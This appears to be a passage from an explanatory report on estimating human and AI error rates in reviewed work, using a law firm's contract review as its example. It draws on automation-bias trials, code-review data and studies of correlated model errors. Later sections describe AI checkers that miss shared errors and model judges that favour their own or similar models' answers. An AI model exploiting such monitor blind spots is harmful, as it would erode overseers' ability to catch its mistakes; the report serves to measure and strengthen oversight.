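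*Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that builds the floor, the minimum probability that several actions fail together, into the model itself. It comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry. Analysts traditionally had to examine thousands of combinations of failures. With the EPRI method, they look for one believable mistake that would defeat a whole group of actions, write a short account of how it would happen, and enter it in the model as a single event. A separate event represents all the dependencies nobody has analysed. Because that event appears in the model only once, a shared cause such as a heart attack should not be counted twice.

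A law firm can use the same approach without borrowing numbers from the nuclear industry, by asking which single mistake would get past every check. Suppose that once in 500 reviews someone uploads an old version of the contract. The model, the lawyer and the senior lawyer all work from that file, so they can all agree and still be reviewing a contract that is no longer in force. If the draft is wrong 10 percent of the time and three independent checks miss 20, 10 and 5 percent of errors, the probability that an error gets past all three is 0.0001. The wrong file adds 0.002, which is twenty times as much.

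The firm's failure rate therefore can't fall below about one in 500, however many people compare the draft with the file. A fourth check of that kind would barely reduce the risk, while a short message asking the client to confirm the current version could remove most of what remains. An office that can't name a mistake that all its checks would miss probably hasn't looked hard enough, and should doubt a calculated failure rate of one in a million.

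### Independent protection layers

Chemical and oil companies use a stricter rule in layer of protection analysis, a simplified way to estimate whether a plant has enough safeguards. A safeguard counts as an independent protection layer only if it can prevent the accident by itself, doesn't depend on the event that started the problem or on any other layer being counted, and can be tested.

Suppose a sensor controls the filling of a tank. If it sticks, the tank may overflow. An analyst can credit a separate float switch that closes the inlet valve, but not a high-level alarm that reads the same sensor, because the alarm won't sound when the sensor sticks. If the sensor sticks once in ten years and the switch fails once in 100 demands, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. Also crediting the alarm with catching nine cases in ten would wrongly lower the estimate to once in 10,000 years.

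Under this rule, most of the checks in the contract review earn no credit against a missing exception.

| Check | What limits it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting model rereads its summary | Same model and instruction as the draft | No |
| Second model compares quotations | Sees only the passages the draft quotes | No |
| Lawyer compares each statement with the clause it cites | Starts from the draft | No |
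| Lawyer lists the exceptions before opening the draft | Needs the right contract file | Yes |
| Senior lawyer reads only the summary | Relies on the earlier checks | No |

Using another developer's model instead of the drafting model for the first check would not automatically earn credit either, since different models can make the same mistakes. Even the lawyer's own list earns credit only for errors in the draft, because if someone uploaded the wrong contract, her list will be wrong too.

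The rule also requires evidence that the layer works, and a signature alone isn't enough. The firm would have to keep the lawyer's lists, compare some of them with someone else's careful readings, and record how many exceptions she missed.

The all-or-nothing rule, which gives no credit to a partly dependent check, is deliberately harsh. At high dependence, a second checker with a basic HEP of 0.1 still catches 45 percent of the errors the first one missed, so the check may be worth keeping. THERP's graded levels of dependence are better for deciding which checks to pay for. The all-or-nothing rule makes more sense when a firm has to assure a client or an insurer that its work is safe, because it doesn't rely on anyone's guess about the degree of dependence.

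Independent checking also takes time. If the lawyer reads every contract before she opens the draft, the firm loses much of the time the model was supposed to save. In the earlier example with hard and easy documents, 3.45 percent of documents had an error that the lawyer missed. If the firm adds an independent reading of only the hard documents, and the new reader misses 40 percent of the remaining errors, the failure rate falls to 1.65 percent. This takes a tenth of the extra reading needed to cover every document. Adding the same reading for all the easy documents could remove at most another 0.45 percentage points.

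## How well people catch AI errors

The lawyer in the contract review reads the model's draft before judging it, and the draft may influence where she looks. The event tree should therefore use the conditional probability that she misses an error, given that the model made it and she has seen the model's output. Her record on contracts she reads unaided is only a starting point for estimating that probability.

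### Automation bias as dependence

In HRA terms, automation bias is dependence between the model's failure and the reviewer's. THERP's equation, conditional HEP = *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*, can describe this dependence if *k* is the probability that the reviewer would get the same point wrong without the model. Any conditional probability above *k* fits the equation for some value of *a*, so the analyst has to assume very little to use it.

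Applying the five standard values of *a* to a lawyer and a model is an extrapolation, because THERP's developers wrote them for successive human actions. The usual questions for choosing between the values, such as how close together the actions are, hardly help with a model that drafts a summary in seconds. The equation also can't produce a conditional HEP lower than *k*, although a lawyer might be more careful than usual after seeing the client's name wrong in the first line of a draft.

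*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) applies the distinction between commission and omission to automation bias. A reviewer can follow a wrong output despite evidence against it (commission) or overlook something because the system didn't flag it (omission). Most of the trials below test commission, usually by showing a doctor a wrong diagnosis. The lawyer's missing exception is an omission, so she has nothing to disagree with, and her miss probability could well be higher than in the trials.

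### Experiments before language models

The main trial behind Stein's argument took place in 2022 and 2023 and used models that analyze chest X-rays. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in patients aged 80 or over.

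Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which should have revealed the bias. Clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The improvement over biased AI without heatmaps was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2 points) doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

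On these figures, a model without heatmaps improves average accuracy if fewer than about one case in five gets a biased prediction, since 2.9/(2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 0.20. The trial also gives a rough value for *a*. Under THERP's equation, the chance of a correct answer is (1 − *a*)(1 − *k*), so *a* is one minus the ratio of the two accuracies, or 1 − 61.7/73.0 ≈ 0.15. This is very close to THERP's moderate level, but it probably understates the effect of a wrong prediction, because a biased model could be wrong about one of the three diagnoses and right about the others.

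*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older mammography study that found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied *a* |
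|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.75 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.69 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.45 |

The values of *a* are probably too high, because the first column shows the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was correct, and they might have done worse with no suggestion. Even so, the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

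### Trials with language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

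The doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the others. If they did as well as the other group on the three cases without errors, they were right in about 62 percent of the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70 percent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who saw a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

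A dermatology study lets us calculate the conditional miss probability directly. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The table uses the study's published counts to sort all 736 decisions by who was right at first.

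| First answers | Decisions | Doctor's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right, CORA right | 473 | 6 |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong | 48 | 17 |
| Doctor wrong, CORA right | 171 | 61 |
| Doctor wrong, CORA wrong | 44 | 44 |

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the doctors' final answers were wrong in 61 of those, or 66 percent. An analyst who assumed independence would have predicted 29 percent, the doctors' average error rate without AI. Part of the gap comes from shared difficulty, since these cases were also harder for the doctors, who got 48 percent of them wrong when working alone. The rest comes from CORA's influence, as doctors switched to a wrong answer in 17 of the 48 cases they had first got right. Influence alone gives an *a* of 17/48, or 0.35. Including shared difficulty raises *a* to about 0.52, very close to THERP's high level.

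The average combines two very different rates. In cases where the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, doctors gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported CORA's answer (*a* = 0.65), but in only 2 of 25 when they thought that none did (*a* = 0.08). The doctors and the system were the same in both situations. The researchers didn't assign these judgements at random, and a doctor who was already half persuaded may have judged the sources more generously. But a single dependence level for "doctor and AI" is clearly too crude. In the contract review, the draft quotes the main clause accurately, so a lawyer who looks up the quotation will find real support for a misleading summary.

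Doctors also made mistakes by not following CORA. More than half of their remaining errors, 67 of 128, were on questions that CORA had answered correctly. Accepting CORA's answer every time would have led to 92 errors. This result may not carry over from exam questions to patients, whom a doctor can examine and question. Still, it fits a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), in which doctors with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources but not clearly better than the AI alone.

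Reviewers did much better in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial in which pathologists worked with and without an image-reading model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the researchers counted 12 of those errors, or a tenth, as cases of harm from adopting its wrong answer. Counting cases that the pathologists would have got wrong anyway would raise the miss probability. Pathologists can see the whole slide and read slides for a living, which probably makes a wrong label easier to reject than a wrong recommendation about a written case.

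### What changes the miss probability

People seem likely to miss more errors when errors are rare. Stein warns that an aid that is right 95 percent of the time may do the most damage after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. The trials provide little evidence about this because most of them contain far more errors than real work would. The doctors in Pakistan could encounter an error in half of their cases, and the radiologists could encounter one in 30 percent of theirs after the first ten cases. In the lung trial, the model was wrong only 2.3 percent of the time and the reviewers did well, but the trial differed from the others in too many other ways for a fair comparison.

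Errors can also be much further apart in real work than in a trial. If a model gets 1 percent of drafts wrong and the lawyer checks ten a week, she will see a wrong draft about once every ten weeks, and if she misses it, she may never find out. A trial that lasts an afternoon can't reproduce those long gaps or that lack of feedback.

Expertise helps reviewers catch errors, but experts still miss some, as the mammography results also show. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues that used 200 radiology reports with planted errors, such as omissions and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists caught 89.3 percent of the errors, and less senior doctors caught 80.0 percent. The miss probabilities, about 11 and 20 percent, are for proofreading, so they are a better guide to *k* than to reviewers' performance when an AI has already suggested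 the answer.

Warnings may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in using AI assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a coloured traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both warnings together, so we don't know which one worked. A green light on a wrong answer can also make matters worse.

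Stein cites experiments from 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds. Merely requiring people to follow procedure did not protect them in the same way. Teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. For the law firm, this suggests that one named lawyer should answer for the accuracy of the summary, and that a second signature adds little if each lawyer assumes the other has read the schedules.

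Stein also recommends that reviewers form a view before seeing the AI's output, at least for findings that matter to safety. In Chanda and colleagues' study, every doctor did this, and they still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers. Everett and colleagues compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion, and both arrangements improved on conventional resources. Judging first therefore does not fully solve the problem, and its main advantage may be that it leaves a record of disagreement. If a third doctor had decided every case in which exactly one of the first two opinions was right, that doctor would have reviewed 219 of the 736 decisions and could have restored all 17 abandoned answers. In practice, the third doctor would also see some cases in which both opinions were wrong in different ways.

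The lawyer's own list of exceptions likewise protects the client only if the lawyer can't quietly drop an exception after reading a confidently worded draft. The firm could have her save the list before opening the draft and explain any later deletion to the senior lawyer.

### Slow document review

Most research on automation bias concerns pilots, doctors and others who have seconds or minutes to decide. Stein writes about nuclear regulation, where a single technical review can take months, which makes it closer to legal work. The extra time helps because several people examine the same material and have to justify their conclusions in writing, which gives others a chance to object.

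Stein argues that slow work creates other risks:

- **Habituation.** After months of good results, reviewers start to treat the AI's silence as evidence that nothing is wrong.
- **Offloading.** A submission is so long that reviewers let the AI decide whether it is complete.
- **Loss of skill.** People who no longer do the routine checks forget how to do them.
- **Diffused responsibility.** Everyone assumes that someone else has checked the AI's output.

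These risks are plausible, but Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence for them, since regulators have hardly begun to use AI in this way. The argument combines short experiments with what people know about organisations. Nobody has measured how a reviewer's probability of missing an error changes over two years of working with a reliable model.

Written justifications could also stop being good evidence that someone checked the work. A lawyer who had to explain her conclusion about a contract used to read it first. If the model writes the explanation, the file looks just as thorough, but she may not have read the contract. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, sees the same danger in safety analysis, where a polished paragraph can hide that a rating has no documentary basis.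 He proposes that the AI attach a source and a status, such as "unsupported", to each claim. This would make a missing source visible, but Chanda and colleagues' results are a reminder that a source can also persuade people of something false.

### Twice as much code to review

Programming provides the best long-term record of how checking changes when AI increases output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests (proposed code changes) that each developer completed. Completed pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

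Pull requests tripled but the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied increasingly on automated review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

People approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. The record doesn't show whether the reviewers read the changes carefully.

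Despite all this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly. This is reassuring, and the simplest explanation, which may be right, is that the automated reviews and the remaining human ones caught enough faults. But a change is reverted only if it was faulty, review missed the fault, and someone later noticed it and chose to undo the change. If *d* is the share of changes with a fault, *m* the probability that review misses a fault, and *v* the probability that a missed fault leads to a revert, the share of changes reverted is *dmv*.

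Suppose *d* is 10 percent, *m* is 20 percent and *v* is 50 percent. One change in 100 then gets reverted. If AI halves the share of faulty changes but hurried reviewers miss faults twice as often, the revert rate is still one in 100, even though checking has got worse. A fall in *v* could also hide a problem, because when AI makes repairs easier, developers may prefer to write a fix rather than undo the original change. Bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold by April 2026, He and colleagues estimate, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They can't tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones. In another check, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

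Counting reverts also misses faults that nobody has noticed, and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. A misleading legal summary is likely to go unnoticed, because it can sit in a client's file for years before anyone relies on it. A firm that counted complaints after doubling its output could easily conclude that its checks were as good as before, even if they had become worse.

Other studies have measured how much effort people put into code review, with mixed results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 percent of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and 46 percent for the others, although people still reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests written without AI,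 as before. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. These measures of effort can't be treated as miss probabilities, because a brief review of clean code may miss less than a long review of bad code.

### Two experts review a model's HRA

A small case shows reviewers catching a good many AI errors. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, had the language model Claude Opus 4.1 write an HRA of a reactor accident, a leak from a broken tube in a steam generator, using IDHEAS-ECA. Two experts in the method, Xing and Chang, then reviewed it. The model knew a great deal about reactors and produced a structured analysis that looked competent, but the experts found numerous errors of method:

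- It went straight to the human failure events without the required account of the scenario, timeline and task analysis.
- It divided the operators' work too finely. For example, it treated cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure as two events, although operators alternate between them and analysts usually model them as one.
- It gave some performance influencing factors a "positive" state, which the method doesn't have.
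- It called the fifth mental function "teamwork" instead of "interteam coordination", and then used it for an accident that doesn't normally need coordination between teams.
- It named the dominant failure modes before anyone had calculated a probability.

Some of these errors are omissions, which should be the hardest kind to notice. The experts noticed them because they knew the method well, and it prescribes what an analysis must contain. The lawyer has no list of what a summary must contain unless the firm makes one. It probably also helped that the experts' only task was to find faults in the document, while the lawyer has to deliver a summary by a deadline.

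A miss probability can't be calculated from this case because nobody knows how many errors there were in total. The reviewers were experts in the method, but some possible errors were outside their expertise. Hildebrandt and Arigi note that two pressure settings in the model's scenario might come from different plant designs. Confirming that would require documents from a real plant, and the scenario didn't describe one.

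### Planting known errors

A firm can measure its reviewers' miss probability by planting errors. If it plants 50 errors and its lawyers miss 10, the estimated miss probability is 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 10 to 34 percent. Stein recommends running such tests blind at regular intervals and recording how often reviewers change the AI's output. A falling detection rate would be a warning, but a falling rate of changes is harder to interpret because it could also mean that the AI has improved.

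Planted errors have to resemble real ones. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* tested people and AI models partly on reports with 127 planted errors. It then examined 800 consecutive real reports and found an error rate of 14.6 percent, lower than in the test sets. Omissions were the most common type. Someone planting errors can easily add a wrong date but forget to remove a paragraph. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. Seven errors went undetected by every system, and all seven were omissions. People may not share this weakness, but a test without omissions couldn't show whether they do.

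Reviewers who know they are being tested will also look harder. To avoid this, the firm has to mix the planted errors into ordinary work at roughly the natural rate. If 2 percent of drafts contain a planted error, the lawyers must check 2,500 drafts to see 50 planted errors. A firm that can't wait that long could plant errors more often and treat the measured miss probability as a lower limit on the real one.

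### Comparing two reviewers

The other way uses real errors and doesn't require anyone to know the total beforehand. Suppose two lawyers separately check the same batch of drafts. The first finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 of the errors are on both lists. The second lawyer found 18 of the first lawyer's 30 errors, or 60 percent. If she finds 60 percent of all errors, her 24 imply a total of 24/0.6 = 40. In general, the estimate is

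total errors ≈ (first list × second list) / errors on both lists = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

Together the lawyers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, leaving about four of the estimated 40 that neither found. The first lawyer's estimated miss probability is 10/40, or 25 percent, and the second's is 16/40, or 40 percent. Someone has to remove false alarms from the lists before making these calculations, because a correct statement that only one lawyer marks as wrong would inflate the estimated total.

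The calculation assumes that the lawyers' misses are independent, and dependence usually makes the estimate too low. Suppose the batch contains another 20 errors, all of them missing exceptions in schedules. Both lawyers start from the draft, and neither reads the schedules. Their lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 40, but the true total is 60. Together they missed 24 errors instead of four, and the first lawyer's miss probability is 50 percent instead of 25. If the lawyers specialise, with one concentrating on dates and the other on liability, their lists overlap less and the estimate can be too high.

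Reviewers can agree with each other and still miss errors. For *RadCLARE*, two radiologists examined 1,000 reports and identified 506 errors, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 0.77 is good. But two people who overlook the same omission count as agreeing, so a high kappa doesn't show that the radiologists found every error.

A firm can combine the two methods to look for errors that both lawyers tend to miss. Someone plants ten omissions in the drafts before the lawyers start. Suppose the lawyers together find four of the ten, and six of the 36 real errors they find are omissions. If they catch real and planted omissions at the same rate, the batch contained about 6/0.4 = 15 real omissions, and they missed about nine. That is more than twice the four missed errors of all kinds estimated from the overlap between their lists. Ten planted errors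 give only a rough figure, so the firm should pool results from several batches before relying on it.

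## Using one AI to check another

A second model can read a contract in minutes, so it costs much less than a second lawyer. Suppose the firm asks it not only to compare quotations but to read the whole contract and look for anything the first model's draft got wrong or left out. How much this check adds depends on how often the second model misses the errors the first model actually makes.

### Programs written separately

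Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately and the computer takes the majority's answer, which works best if the programs fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do. (This is the Leveson who developed STPA.)

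Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

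Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also shared mistakes. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

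Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A recent repetition with AI in place of the students supports the original result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to coding agents running 23 models, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake, made by agents from several developers, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

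Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, presumably because two of their members shared a mistake.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

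*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong, using data from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Pairs agreed on 60 percent of the questions they both got wrong, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

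Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. It is still a problem, because contracts also contain clauses that are easy to misread in a particular way.

More accurate models agreed more often. On Helm, the agreement rate rose to about 74 percent when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Sharing a developer raised the rate by only about 2 percentage points.

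Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, CAPA. It measures how much more often two models agree than two independent models of the same accuracy would. Zero means no extra agreement, and 1 is the maximum. Different wrong answers count as disagreement. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as fairly similar. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

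Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen model accepted 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

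### From agreement to a miss probability

An agreement rate of 60 percent covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a miss probability. Kim and colleagues' other averages for Helm make the conversion possible. Pairs of models gave different answers to 31 percent of all questions, and to 76 percent of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. At least one was therefore wrong on 0.31/0.76, or about 41 percent, of all questions. Pairs gave the same wrong answer to the other 24 percent of the questions that at least one got wrong. Since pairs gave the same answer 60 percent of the time when both were wrong, both were wrong on 0.24/0.60, or 40 percent, of the questions that at least one got wrong, which is 16 percent of all questions.

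The table shows what follows for an average pair and for a pair in which both models are one standard deviation more accurate.

| | Average pair | More accurate pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each model wrong | 29% | 15% |
| Both wrong | 16% | 9% |
| Second wrong when the first is wrong | 57% | 61% |
| Second gives the same wrong answer when the first is wrong | 34% | 45% |
| THERP's *a* | 0.40 | 0.54 |

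Both values of *a* are closest to THERP's high level of dependence, 0.5. More accurate models repeat a larger share of each other's mistakes, but they share fewer mistakes in total because each makes fewer. The trend is therefore a reason to distrust agreement between strong models, but it doesn't justify using weaker ones.

The miss probability depends on the check. A program that compares two models' answers misses an error only when both make the same mistake, so its miss probability is 34 percent for an average pair. But a yes-or-no question such as "Does Schedule 4 limit clause 12?" has only one wrong answer, so two models that both get it wrong always agree. The 57 percent figure is the better guide for such questions.

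Other researchers report correlations between models' errors, which an analyst can also convert. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models are both wrong as

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their error probabilities and ρ is the correlation. If both error probabilities equal *k*, dividing by *k* gives *k* + ρ(1 − *k*), which is THERP's equation with ρ in place of *a*.

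Most of the recent correlations are also closest to high dependence. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found correlations between models from different families of 0.46 on an easier set of questions and 0.38 on a harder one. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found average correlations of 0.33 to 0.39 on three language tasks. Gorbett and colleagues' figure for the written answers of 15 open models was lower, at 0.25, which is closer to moderate dependence.

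*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading models, used as checkers, overlapped by only 16 percent on research tasks and 21 percent on coding tasks. This seems to be evidence against shared errors. But if each model were wrong 10 percent of the time, independent errors would overlap by only about 5 percent, so the checkers' errors could still be quite dependent.

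### Where the THERP comparison breaks down

A correlation equals THERP's *a* only when the two error probabilities are the same. Suppose the drafting model gets 5 percent of clauses wrong, the checking model gets 20 percent wrong, and the correlation is 0.4. Both are wrong on about 4.5 percent of clauses, so the checker misses 90 percent of the drafter's errors and *a* is 0.87. If the models swap jobs, the checker misses only 22 percent and *a* is 0.18, although the share of clauses that both get wrong is unchanged. In an extreme case among Knight and Leveson's programs, program 20 failed on all 323 inputs that made program 8 fail, but program 8 failed on only 35 percent of those that made program 20 fail.

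The leaderboard models also answered the questions separately, whereas a checker is normally given the draft. Seeing the draft could make an error easier to spot or easier to accept, so the correlation between separate answers may be higher or lower than the correlation between a drafter's errors and a checker's failures to catch them.

Correlations between pairs of models are also not enough to predict how often larger groups fail together. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17, about 2.5 times as many as a statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families but were equivalent to only about two independent votes. When all nine agreed on the main task, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never all be wrong together. Some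 of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people on sentences that can be ambiguous.

### Another developer's model

A model's check of its own work isn't independent just because it happens in a new session. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written them. For all six, the odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was their own. At those ratios, a checker that accepts 30 percent of other models' errors would accept about 50 to 79 percent of its own. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also found that models accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and that strong reasoning models gained most from a checker from a different family.

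Adding a review by another developer's model helps, but how much is less certain. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7 percent. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

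Planted errors give only a rough measure of how well an AI checker works, as they do with human reviewers. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues for testing the checker on errors the drafting model itself made.

A more independent checker can be worse if it is less accurate. If two models are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 4.2 percent of clauses. A checker with the same accuracy and a correlation of 0.26 reduces this to 3.3 percent, but one that is wrong 20 percent of the time raises it to 5.1 percent. Gorbett and colleagues found correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them when they read answers from the models' internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 percent within families to 8.9 percent across them, and it rose slightly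 when they read the activity another way.

AI checkers differ greatly in how many errors they catch. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems found 57 to 73 percent of the subtle errors planted in scientific papers, while two open models tuned for reviewing found under 3 percent of all planted errors. A firm should first find models that catch most errors in its own kind of document, then choose one of them from a different family than the drafting model.

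### Hiding the first model's work

The firm could also keep the first model's reasoning, or the whole draft, from the checker, though the evidence for this is weaker. Song's experiment graded reviews by F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. Reviewing in a new session instead of the original conversation raised the score from 27.1 to 28.6 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Withholding the original request from outside reviewers raised the scores of the two weaker models by 2 to 3 points but did not raise the strongest model's score.

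Answering questions separately from the draft seems more promising. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes Chain-of-Verification, a method in which a model writes questions about its draft, answers them independently and then revises the draft. This reduces made-up statements. In the contract review, the second model could answer "Which schedules limit the right to leave?" from the contract alone. This is easy to try, but it won't help if both models misread the schedule in the same way.

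### Different sources and plain lookups

Some errors come from the material rather than the model. Ron and colleagues traced some of their programs' failures to an ambiguous passage about angles in the specification. A different model reading the same ambiguous text or bad scan may well make the same mistake. The firm could give the checker the supplier's digital copy instead of its own scan. None of the experiments here measures how much a second source helps, but *Trusting the Tool* notes that models correct themselves best with reliable outside feedback.

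Much of the evidence on using one AI to check another comes from testing whether models can tell if a paper's references exist. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models to classify 100 references, half of them invalid, and allowed them to search online. The models averaged 38 percent accuracy, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Newer or more specialised systems do much better. In a small pilot reported in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged 9 of 10 non-existent references. The system in *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), which checks references against retrieved sources, identified 97.1 percent of known fabrications. Looking references up in an ordinary database avoids relying on a model's judgement.

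Lookups make mistakes too. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) flags every reference without a perfect match in online records. A person must then check each flagged reference, and some turn out to cite earlier versions of real papers. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its first version, lowering the share of fabricated references in a set of AI surveys from 17 percent to about 0.14 percent after a more careful audit. At that rate, 10,000 references would contain about 14 fabrications. A lookup that found them all but wrongly flagged 2 percent of the real references would also produce about 200 false alarms.

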